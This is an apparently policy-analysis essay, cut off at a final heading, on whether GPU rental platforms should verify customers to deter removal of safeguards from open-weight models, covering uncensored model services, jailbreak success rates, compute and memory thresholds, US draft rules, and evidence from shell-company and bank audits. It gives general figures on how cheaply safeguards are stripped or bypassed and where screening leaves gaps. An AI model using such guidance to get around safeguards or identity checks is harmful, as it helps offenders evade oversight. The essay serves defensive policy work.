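A person with no hardware and no technical skill can use a website that runs an uncensored model. Lin and colleagues identified 52 of these services by working out which models they ran. Thirty-seven offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, with some services offering more than one kind. About a third sold credits, slightly more sold subscriptions, and the rest were free. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users charged from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Developers can pay much less by buying access in bulk. 10a Labs found a company charging $0.20 per million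 tokens sent to its uncensored model.

Mainstream suppliers mostly stay out of this business. When Sokhansanj checked a large service that resells access to AI models, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. But a single hosted service can supply thousands of people, much as a single download can, and its users never deal with a GPU supplier. The operator does need GPUs, but if it rents them, its business account and months of steady use would look to the rental platform like those of any other small company running a chatbot.

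The remaining route requires no altered model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that this large Chinese open-weight model helped with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when manipulated. NIST, the US standards agency, published a joint British and American evaluation of an earlier version, Kimi K3. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, even without manipulation.

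### Whether offenders would settle for these routes

Screening can still help even though alternatives exist. Many offenders are impatient or not very skilled, and they may give up when the most convenient route closes. Public copies of models with their safeguards removed may also be out of date, or damaged by the removal. If so, someone who wanted a good model would still have to make one.

There is decent evidence that offenders prefer convenience. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied criminals' use of AI using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Most of those who had taken up AI used mainstream products, not tools built for crime. Unskilled users got little from AI coding assistants because ready-made attack scripts were already available. The study also found encouraging signs that safeguards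 on mainstream products were limiting harm. Small obstacles therefore seem to matter, at least in cybercrime.

However, this is a problem for rental screening, because renting a GPU and retraining a model was never the convenient route. An offender who won't make the effort to find an uncensored copy is unlikely to make one. The evidence better supports putting obstacles where people seeking convenience go, such as chatbots and model-sharing sites. 10a Labs' data on software also support this. The researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that used uncensored models, and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious. The number of new applications per month began to climb in mid-2025, as existing models were becoming easier to install and months before the jump in new models. One family of models powered 30% of the applications, mainly because installing it took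 a single command.

Cybercriminals may not be typical, either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Image generators are usually much smaller than language models, so they are easy to run at home. Offenders evidently do switch to modified models when mainstream products consistently refuse and the modified models are easy to run.

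Public copies of modified models are also better than they need to be for this argument to hold. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Only 2.6% of the modified models' responses were nonsense, and another 0.6% were errors. Lin and colleagues tested a random sample of 84 uncensored models and found a lower compliance rate of 69%, compared with 23% for models with safeguards. Someone who downloads a model at random might therefore be disappointed, but people can try several or follow recommendations.

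Both experiments measured whether models would answer, not whether the answers were correct. The best evidence on correctness comes from Dombrowski and colleagues, who found that removing safeguards hardly changed a model's accuracy on harmless questions about related subjects. A beginner's own edited model might well be worse than a downloaded one, since even Young's best edits left two recent models refusing far more often than copies other people had published.

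### What is left for screening

Someone who would rather rent a GPU than download an already fine-tuned model probably needs a model that isn't available to download. It could be new, very large, or trained on data that nobody else has.

After a developer releases a model, anyone who wants an uncensored copy has to make it until someone else shares one. This period matters more than it used to because open-weight models are now close to the best. Epoch AI puts their average lag behind closed models since January 2026 at four months. But the wait for an uncensored copy is probably short. Sokhansanj saw output rise after major releases, and one producer in the 10a Labs study altered models from 72 different families in 79 days. These studies did not measure the delay for individual models. Screening is unlikely to lengthen the wait for a small model, since a hobbyist can alter it at home with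 a gaming card. For a larger model, screening might add days or weeks, which would be useful if the model could, for example, find software flaws that defenders had not yet fixed.

A published copy of a very large model is less useful because running it takes a cluster, as with Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts the newer model in the three-trillion-parameter class, so even at four bits per parameter its weights would need more than eleven times the memory of the 128 GB desktop in the table. Platforms can therefore screen the people who use an altered copy as well as the person who made it. Users could avoid these checks, however, if one operator got past them and offered the model as a hosted service.

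The third case is a person with a private collection of harmful material who wants to teach a model something it doesn't know. No public copy of the model would meet this need, and the person has good reason not to publish the result, so blocking the training job prevents that model from being made. Demand for such jobs may grow as developers remove dangerous material before release. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Restoring the lost skill would take suitable data and further training, and training a model of that size would almost certainly require rented or institutional hardware.

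Lin and colleagues recommend that cloud and rental companies, including Vast.ai, vet customers' training data more strictly. This would target the right person in the third case, but it would miss anyone who edits a model directly, without training it. Lin and colleagues also found 398 public datasets containing toxic material, and someone who needs nothing more specialised can use them to train a small model at home.

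## Deciding which customers and jobs to screen

The renters screening could stop are mostly people working with very large models or with data nobody else has. A platform can't recognise them at sign-up, so it needs a rule for choosing whom to check. It could check everybody, only customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing, only foreigners, or only customers who do something suspicious. US officials have focused on large amounts of computing and on foreigners because they were worried about foreign hackers and rival states. Rules written for those purposes miss most of the jobs that remove a model's safeguards.

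### Checking only the largest jobs

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check customers who use enough computing to train a frontier AI model. The company would identify the customer and its beneficial owners, ask in broad terms what the computing was for, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The paper suggested initially setting the threshold at roughly the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a total number of arithmetic operations, so they could apply the threshold without looking at customers' code or data. Warnings would go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached the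 threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

This design is sensible for its purpose. Egan and Heim expected customers to use either very little computing or enormous amounts, with hardly any near the threshold. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and a customer with that budget has the resources to complete the paperwork.

At the prices used earlier, the longest removal that Feng and colleagues measured costs about $6, so a renter could repeat it some four million times before the scheme produced its first warning. Egan and Heim accepted this gap because they thought that a threshold low enough to catch every model would burden the industry and collect too much information to be useful. They acknowledged that some models needing little computing already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but left those risks to other safeguards, such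 as intelligence monitoring of people already under suspicion. Their scheme also leaves out the computing used to run models, so it would not cover someone who rents ten GPUs for weeks to use a stripped copy of Kimi K3.

Lowering the threshold would not help much. A computing threshold works when a customer needs a lot of computing to make a dangerous model. With an open-weight model, the developer has already paid for the training, and a renter can fine-tune the model for a few dollars. A threshold low enough to catch this renter would also catch nearly everyone who fine-tunes anything.

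Egan and Heim also suggested combining their scheme with a 2021 executive order that directed the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify foreign customers. All customers would then get light checks, and those above the compute threshold would get thorough ones. This combination fits rental marketplaces better than their main scheme does.

### The US proposal to check foreign customers

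The Department of Commerce acted on that order in January 2024 by publishing a draft rule with no minimum size. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The draft covered American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which means computing on which customers can run their own choice of software, such as a single GPU rented for an hour. It also covered free trials.

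Every provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to obtain a name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and it would have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer connected. Marketplaces already collect much of this, or reserve the right to. The main new requirement was to verify the details, with documents or by other means, until the provider could reasonably believe it knew who the customer was. Providers would also have needed a procedure for customers they could not verify, such as refusing them, limiting the account or watching it more closely. They would have had to keep records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

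The draft also required the provider to identify a company's beneficial owners, defined as people who exercise substantial control over the customer or who own or control at least 25% of it. If five people own a firm equally, none of them meets the ownership test, so the provider has to find out who exercises substantial control. The requirement adds nothing when one person rents under their own name. It matters more when a company rents GPUs to run an uncensored chatbot, because the account may be in the name of a newly registered firm.

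Limiting the checks to foreigners has two drawbacks. The draft counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so it exempted would-be offenders there. It also saved providers less work than it seems to, because they would still have had to determine whether each customer and each beneficial owner was a US person, and to use reasonable diligence in checking the identity of anyone who claimed to be one.

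Under the draft, an American provider would also have had to ensure that its foreign resellers, which rent computing from one company and sell it on to others, ran identification programmes of their own. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This would have covered a foreign platform that rents American cloud machines and lets them out by the hour. It is less clear how the draft applied to peer-to-peer marketplaces. It defined a provider as any US person that offers such a service, which, read literally, includes a hobbyist renting out a gaming card. The marketplace would presumably have run the programme for its hosts, but the definitions don't specify this, and platforms such as Runpod describe themselves as only a venue.

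The draft also required a provider that knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks to report it to the department within 15 days. The report had to say who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training involved, and when it would start and finish. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, which includes fine-tuning. But the reporting requirement applied only to models that met technical conditions the department would publish separately, and the main category of covered models started at tens of billions of parameters. Depending on those conditions, a foreign customer who fine-tuned one of the largest open-weight models might have triggered a report, but one who fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model probably would not have. Direct editing arguably didn't count as training, because it involves no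 learning from data.

A provider would rarely know what a customer was training unless the customer told it. The i2Coalition, a trade association for internet companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications for these reports. This would have cost providers little and probably been adequate for honest AI companies, but a person who planned to misuse a model would sign a false certification.

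As far as the public record shows, the rule never took effect. AGORA listed it as proposed and not enacted in March 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. The Department of Commerce (2024) based the draft on two executive orders, a 2021 order on identifying foreign customers and a broader 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The 2021 order, which Trump issued at the end of his first term, still gives the department a basis for the identity checks.

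### Export controls on rented computing

More recent US action has come through export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad. For a long time these controls did not apply to rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, concluded in 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore legally rent one in another country.

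The bureau narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a seller to get a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to an overseas data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. The rule applies to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

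Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, gives the threshold for a significant amount: 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

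989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

A small removal job needs one GPU, far below the threshold of 760. At $3.30 per GPU-hour, 760 GPUs would cost about $2,500 an hour, more than 30 times the spending limit on a new Runpod account. Even jobs on the largest open-weight models fall well below the threshold. Holding Kimi K3 in memory at four bits per parameter takes ten GPUs, or 1.3% of the threshold, and fine-tuning it in the most straightforward way takes 240, or just under a third. Because TPP measures capacity rather than use, a customer could also run 700 GPUs all year without reaching the threshold.

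The rule's total appears to cover all of a data centre's customers from the listed countries, including those at linked sites. A provider with many small Chinese clients might therefore have to count even a one-GPU rental. But the rental would count because of where the client has its headquarters, and a private individual doesn't have one. The provider may also need to know something about what the rental is for, because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. The rule isn't aimed at what a customer does to a model's safeguards.

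An earlier rule comes closer to covering small renters. In January 2026 the bureau agreed to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the company receiving the chips to have rigorous KYC procedures to stop unauthorised people from using them remotely, including military users, parties on US restriction lists and anyone working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The requirement has no minimum, so in principle it applies to someone who rents one chip for an hour. A recipient that rents out computing must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would cover fine-tuned models, although the bureau was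 surely thinking of Chinese military use.

This is a useful precedent because it makes screening a condition of selling the chip. That gives an exporter a reason to ask questions, which a marketplace competing for renters lacks. However, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China and seven other places before shipment. A data centre with a few corporate tenants can supply such a list, but a marketplace cannot if its renters sign up on the day they want a machine.

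The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate foreign persons' remote use of controlled technology directly, instead of through the sale of chips. It would not apply to Americans. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the power would depend on a finding that the use of an item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Such a finding would be easier to make about a foreign army's supercomputer than about one rented gaming card. PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* shows that the bill was still with the Senate's banking committee in August 2026.

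### What it would cost to check everyone

China has gone further than the United States in requiring people to identify themselves online. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, makes companies obtain users' real identities before providing internet access, phone lines, domain names, or services for publishing and messaging. The law is mainly meant to control what people say in public, and a rule with that purpose can miss private work. GPUhub's real-name rule likewise does not cover private training.

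Of the four options, only checking every customer reliably covers a one-GPU removal job, whoever runs it. The usual objection is cost, which consists of the check itself, the customers who leave because of it, and the staff and lawyers needed to run the programme. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the relative sizes of these three costs.

Automated services that compare a photographed document with a live picture of the customer typically charge a dollar or two per check. At $1.50, a check costs three times what Volkov spent on removing the safeguards from an 8-billion-parameter model, and 15% of a ten-dollar deposit. It takes a larger share of the platform's own revenue, because the platform passes most of the renter's money to the host. If the platform keeps a quarter, a customer who spends $10 and never returns brings in $2.50, and the check uses up 60% of that. For a customer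 who spends $200 over several months, the platform keeps $50 and the check uses up 3%. The platform can save some money by waiting to run the check until a customer is about to pay, since many people who register never rent anything.

Losing customers could cost more than the checks. Suppose one honest customer in ten gives up when asked for a passport, and customers bring in $50 each on average. The platform then loses $5 for every honest customer it asks, over three times the price of the check. Nobody seems to have published the share who give up in GPU rental. A platform could measure it cheaply by asking a random share of new customers for identification and comparing how often they and the other new customers go on to rent. Renters would have less reason to leave if every competitor made the same request, which is an argument for requiring checks by law rather than leaving them voluntary.

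The fixed costs depend mainly on the size of the firm. The 2024 draft would have required a provider to document its programme, certify it to the Commerce Department every year, report significant changes, track every failed verification, and hand over a copy within ten days of a request. *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, calls these duties potentially burdensome and compares them with those in finance. If one compliance officer, some legal advice and the software cost $200,000 a year, the cost per new customer would be as follows.

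| New customers a year | Fixed cost per customer | Fixed cost plus a $1.50 check | Share of a $10 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200.00 | $201.50 | 2,015% |
| 10,000 | $20.00 | $21.50 | 215% |
| 100,000 | $2.00 | $3.50 | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $1.70 | 17% |

A large marketplace could absorb this cost, but a new one with 1,000 customers could not unless each customer spent far more than the minimum. Applying the same rule to every company would therefore favour large ones. Mistakes would also be expensive. The draft's maximum civil penalty per violation was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and $250,000 is the full price of 25,000 ten-dollar rentals.

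The draft tried to help small firms by requiring a programme suited to the provider's size, letting some resellers adopt their supplier's programme, and envisaging an industry consortium that would share tools and expertise. A shared identity service would do more, because a renter could verify once and use the result on several platforms. That would spread the fixed cost, and fewer customers would give up. Banks show how far compliance costs can grow. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, although that includes much more than identity checks.

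### Checking customers who give a reason for it

A platform can save most of this money by checking only customers who show a warning sign. Under the 2024 draft, a provider could apply for an exemption from the identification rules if it ran an approved programme for spotting and acting on "red flags", such as suspicious identity details, unusual account activity, or a complaint from a victim or the police. Possible responses ranged from contacting the customer to closing the account and notifying the authorities.

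Suppose that ten of a platform's 100,000 renters plan a harmful removal, and that its warning signs flag eight of them along with 5% of the honest renters. The platform then checks about 5,000 people instead of 100,000 and spends $7,500 instead of $150,000. More than 99% of the people it checks are innocent, which would be intolerable if the platform were closing their accounts. But if it only asks them for identification, a mistake does little harm, so even a weak signal can be good enough.

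It is doubtful that warning signs would pick out eight of the ten dangerous customers. They work well against people who open accounts in bulk, pay with stolen cards or attack other computers, but a first-time renter with a valid card who fine-tunes a small model for an hour does none of those things. If the signs caught only one of the ten, the platform would check 5,000 honest customers to find that one, and the other nine would never have to show identification.

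The amount of GPU memory a customer rents at one time is a better trigger for screening, at least for the largest models. A marketplace could let people rent small machines as they do now and ask for verified identification above, say, 300 gigabytes. The weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 take up more than that even at four bits per parameter, so ordinary jobs on either model would require identification. Raising the limit to 1,000 gigabytes would spare many honest customers the check but let customers run jobs on GLM-5.2 without identification.

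The check is also much cheaper relative to the bill at this level. Ten H200s at $3.30 an hour each cost about $790 a day, so a $1.50 check adds 0.2% to the first day's bill. Customers who rent that much are more often companies than students, and companies are used to such requests, although the platform would also have to look into who owns them. Splitting up the job to avoid the check would also be harder, because the GPUs that hold a large model need fast connections between them, and renting a few from each of several platforms is a poor substitute for one large machine. Egan and Heim worried that AI developers might divide large projects the way bank customers began breaking up their deposits when US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000.

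A memory threshold does nothing about small models, but people can get those so easily without renting that checking every small rental would achieve little. It also misses anyone who has a private collection of harmful material and is content to train a small model on it. The threshold would need regular review as smaller models become more capable, as Egan and Heim wanted for theirs. It still seems the best available rule for a marketplace that wants to start now, because it concentrates the checks on customers who have few alternatives to renting and would hardly notice the cost.

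### Privacy, excluded researchers and customers who move abroad

Identity checks create a store of passports, addresses and payment details that thieves and governments may want. The 2024 draft would have added cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the date and time of each connection, all kept for at least two years after the account was last used. A small marketplace may not be able to protect these records, and a dissident who uses AI to analyse leaked documents has good reasons to keep their details out of them.

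Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only billing data and leaves customers' code and files alone. This works for customers who spend millions, because a platform can infer the kind of job from the size of the bill. It can't do that for a customer renting one GPU, so to learn more it must either identify the customer or look at the work. Identifying the customer is usually less intrusive. The draft also contained some protections, requiring providers to limit access to staff who needed it and letting them keep a description of a document instead of a copy. A platform could go further and leave the documents with a specialist company, storing only the result and a reference number that investigators could follow up. This would reduce the damage from a breach of the marketplace but make the specialist a more attractive target.

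Some honest people would fail the checks. Refugees may have no valid passport, teenagers may have no identity documents at all, and automated services handle some countries' documents badly. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could also have banned or restricted accounts from an entire country if it found many people there using American computing for attacks. Researchers who remove safeguards to study them worry instead that a platform that understood their work might refuse it.

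An identity check alone shouldn't trouble those researchers much, because they publish under their own names and wouldn't have to say what the job is. If a platform also asks about purpose, a letter from a university or an employer would usually be enough, but independent researchers, who do some of the work in this field, can't rely on one. For people without documents, the draft allowed providers to verify identity by other means and to offer restricted accounts while a check was pending. It also required procedures for customers whose identity a provider could not confirm. Small platforms have little staff time to handle such cases, so many would probably turn these customers away. A memory threshold limits the harm, because a student with a ten-dollar project would never face the check.

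Customers may also take their business to countries without such rules. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acted alone, it could drive away customers who care most about privacy and eventually weaken its own cloud industry. They respond that American companies dominate the market, that few places can host a frontier training run, and that the government can use its control over chip exports to get other countries to adopt similar rules. They cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world with enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by leading American companies.

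That answer is much weaker for removing safeguards, because ten GPUs fit in two machines, which almost any server room can hold. The United States still has some influence through chip exports. The November rule applies to advanced American chips wherever they are, and the bureau has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. The January rule shows how a government could use the same influence for screening, by requiring buyers who intend to rent out large machines to check their own customers. Such a condition would bind only future buyers, so it would not cover machines already abroad.

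## Verifying identity, and what banks' experience shows

A marketplace that adopted the memory threshold would ask for verified identification from anyone who wanted to rent more than about 300 gigabytes at once. The check takes a few minutes, and a platform can buy it from a specialist company. It links an account to a real person whom investigators could find later, but it can't show what that person plans to do with the machine.

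### What each step can prove

The platform starts by collecting a name, an address, a date of birth and contact details. On their own, these show only what the customer typed. Britain used to require company owners to declare themselves on a public register but did not ask them for proof. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX. Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025.

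Next the customer photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and software examines the layout, security features and expiry date. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes the AI developer's check for some customers, which accepts only a physical government document with a photo and rejects photocopies, screenshots, student cards and digital licences. Such rules keep out weak evidence, but unless the platform can consult the issuing government, it can conclude only that the document looks genuine. Many passports carry a chip with data that the issuing government has digitally signed, and reading the chip gives much stronger evidence than a photograph.

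A genuine document may still belong to someone else, so the customer then takes a live picture of their own face, which software compares with the photo on the document. The software can accept the wrong person or reject the right one, and a stricter setting reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections. Anthropic tells customers that they can fix most failures by retaking the photo in better light or using a different document, which suggests that many of the people who fail are honest. A match shows only that the person in front of the camera resembled the photo at that moment, and someone else may be using the account ten minutes later.

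If the customer is a company, the platform also has to identify its beneficial owner. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and for identification from the person completing the check. This is good evidence that the organisation exists and that a real person has come forward on its behalf, but the listed requirements don't cover who owns it. Many companies have a nominee director, a professional stand-in who may fill the same role at hundreds of other companies without knowing what they do. Checking a nominee's passport doesn't tell the platform who the owner is.

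Linking the payment method means comparing the name on the card or bank account with the name on the identity document. A match is useful because a bank has separately connected that name with a person, but a mismatch proves little, since employers and parents often pay. A card shared by several accounts can also reveal that one customer is behind them.

Banks repeat parts of the identity check over the years because documents expire and companies change hands, but a marketplace may never see a customer again. The most useful time for a marketplace to recheck is just before a large rental, when it could compare a new photo of the customer's face with the one from sign-up. This would reveal some accounts that have passed to another person.

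When identity verification works, the platform learns the customer's real name. Suppose that 20% of people planning a harmful job would give a false identity, and that the check catches 90% of false identities. The check would then turn away 18% of the people planning harmful jobs. Another 2% would get through under a false name, and the remaining 80% would pass because they gave their real identity. The check would affect that 80% only if they gave up when asked for a passport or feared being traced.

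### Posing as customers to test the rules

There seems to be no published test of how well GPU marketplaces verify renters. The closest evidence comes from firms that sell shell companies, which are companies with no real business. They are legal and most have innocent uses, but criminals like them because a company can hold a bank account and own property while its owner stays hidden. More than 180 countries have committed to the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets rules against money laundering. Those standards require that authorities be able to find out who owns a company. In practice, this depends on the seller asking the buyer for identification.

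*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested whether the firms do ask for identity documents. Posing as 21 invented consultants, the researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. They varied the emails at random so that they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the emails. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another version offered extra money for confidentiality.

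A firm counted as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. By that standard, 48% of the replies failed to ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. On average, a customer would have to approach about 12 firms in the international sample, or 11 in a separate American one, to get an offer of an anonymous company. These averages are one divided by the share of approaches that produced such an offer.

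The table gives the results for the international sample, as shares of the emails sent.

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked for no ID | Asked for some ID | Asked for certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
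| Extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

Signs of corruption made almost no difference to the share of firms offering an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues emphasise that firms were also less likely to ask customers who showed these signs for certified identification, the reverse of what the rules require. But this is mostly because fewer firms replied to those customers. Among the firms that did reply, 34% asked the baseline customer for certified documents and 33% asked the corruption-risk customer. Firms therefore seem to have treated the two customers alike, rather than being more lenient with the suspicious one.

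Signs of terrorism had a clearer effect, cutting offers of anonymous companies by more than a third. Offering firms extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents, but no more likely to offer to skip identification altogether.

Most of the firms that did not reply were probably not screening the researchers out. When the researchers wrote to them again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers, about nine in ten ignored that message too.

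### Why rich countries did worse

A customer would have needed to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to get an offer of an anonymous company, 12 in developing countries, and 8 in the rich countries of the OECD. (The later paper by Findley, Gullo and colleagues gives about 10 for the rich countries, which leaves the order unchanged.) No firm in the Cayman Islands, Jersey or the Bahamas made such an offer. American incorporation services did worse at checking identity than firms in every other country but Kenya. Of the American firms that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% internationally. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the American sample asked for certified documents. In *Anonymous shell companies*, which used data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, Allred, Findley and colleagues also found that firms in rich countries complied less. The two research teams overlap,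 so this isn't independent confirmation.

Supervision is a more likely explanation than cost, which can't be the main one if firms in poorer countries did better. Several of the countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, while the United States did not license them at all. The emails provide some support for this. When an American firm read that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, enforced disclosure, the chance that it would offer an anonymous company fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. A similar warning about the FATF made no clear difference to firms elsewhere, perhaps because a small business worries less about a distant standard-setter than about its own tax office.

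Strict laws alone don't seem to be enough. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the first experiment with a database of financial rules and found that firms complied more in places with stricter rules. But the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance between places, and firms in the United States and Britain complied less than those countries' laws would suggest.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with more than 5,400 new approaches, after many countries had tightened their ownership laws. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7% of approaches a decade earlier to 10%, and requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, although refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers call the comparison tentative because they had searched for firms differently and the industry had changed, but it shows no sign that identity checks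 improved.

These experiments probably overstate the firms' compliance. They recorded which documents a firm said it would require, but nobody submitted a forgery to see whether the firm would notice. A firm that asks for a passport and files the copy without checking it would count as compliant.

### What happened at the banks

Banks are larger than incorporation firms, and regulators watch them much more closely, so one would expect them to verify identity better. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021). This time they registered real companies in places with very different reputations, including New Zealand, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, and formed a trust in Pakistan. Research assistants emailed about 5,000 banks three times each to ask for a business account. They used their own names and gave true information, but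 didn't mention the study. The emails varied at random: some added that the owner would not disclose his identity, and the stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

Banks answered 22.7% of the 15,563 emails. Most of the non-responses again had little to do with risk, since roughly three-quarters of the banks had already ignored a harmless test message. When the researchers telephoned 95 of those banks, more than 75% were unreachable at their advertised numbers.

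The refusal to name an owner and the connection with Pakistan each made banks more likely to refuse the customer and less likely to reply at all. Other signs of risk had little effect. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles were, if anything, less likely to be asked for the owner's identification, and turnover made no significant difference. The 2021 draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk, but Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* calls them "moderately responsive to risk" in its summary and describes the effects as small. The team had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, and the scholars expected many more effects and much larger ones.

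The international rules call for a risk-based approach, under which a bank looks harder at a riskier customer, but the banks mostly didn't do this. When they reacted to higher risk at all, they turned the customer away, and they asked the customers they kept for much the same documents as anyone else. In *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that large organisations rely on scripts, standard procedures that staff apply to everyone. Judging whether a consultancy's story makes sense is harder to script than asking for a passport. About a third of the banks' requests for identification didn't specify that it had to be the owner's, so a representative's passport would have satisfied them. In 2011, a British regulator found that more than half of the banks it surveyed had failed to carry out the extra checks on high-risk customers, and some gave as their reason that the customers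 were "very nice".

For a GPU marketplace, this is a reason to prefer a mechanical rule. Software can consistently enforce a rule such as requiring a passport from everyone who rents more than 300 gigabytes. Asking more of renters who seem risky takes the kind of judgement that banks have struggled to exercise, even with far more staff and experience.

### False identities and neglected checks

Even when a marketplace checks identity consistently, some customers will disguise who they are. Some use a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details. Others use documents that AI has generated or altered. Others borrow an account, so a real customer passes the check and someone else uses the machine. Borrowed accounts hinder an investigation least, because the name on file belongs to a real person who may be able to identify the user, while a synthetic identity gives investigators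 no such person to question.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) found that about 1.6 million of the suspicious activity reports filed with it in 2021, or 42%, concerned problems with identity. In about 69% of those, criminals had impersonated someone. In November 2024 FinCEN warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly fraudulent identity documents. These figures leave out the false identities that nobody noticed, which matter most, so they don't show how often identity checks fail. AI image generators have also improved since then, so a photograph of a document is probably weaker evidence now.

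The other danger is that a company has a rule but doesn't apply it. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in the United States in November 2023 to charges that included failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. According to US prosecutors, customers could for years open an account and trade with only an email address if they kept their daily withdrawals below a limit. Binance announced in August 2021 that it would require identification, but some existing customers kept trading without it into 2022.

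Binance used to sign up customers much as GPU marketplaces do now, asking everyone for an email address and exempting those below a limit from identity checks. Such a limit is defensible if the company enforces it and the activity below it is fairly harmless. Binance's delay in checking existing customers is a more specific warning. If a marketplace applied a memory threshold only to new accounts, anyone with an old account could still rent a large machine unchecked, and old accounts would become more valuable to people trying to avoid the rule. It would be better to verify existing customers the next time they exceed the threshold.

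### How AI companies check their own customers

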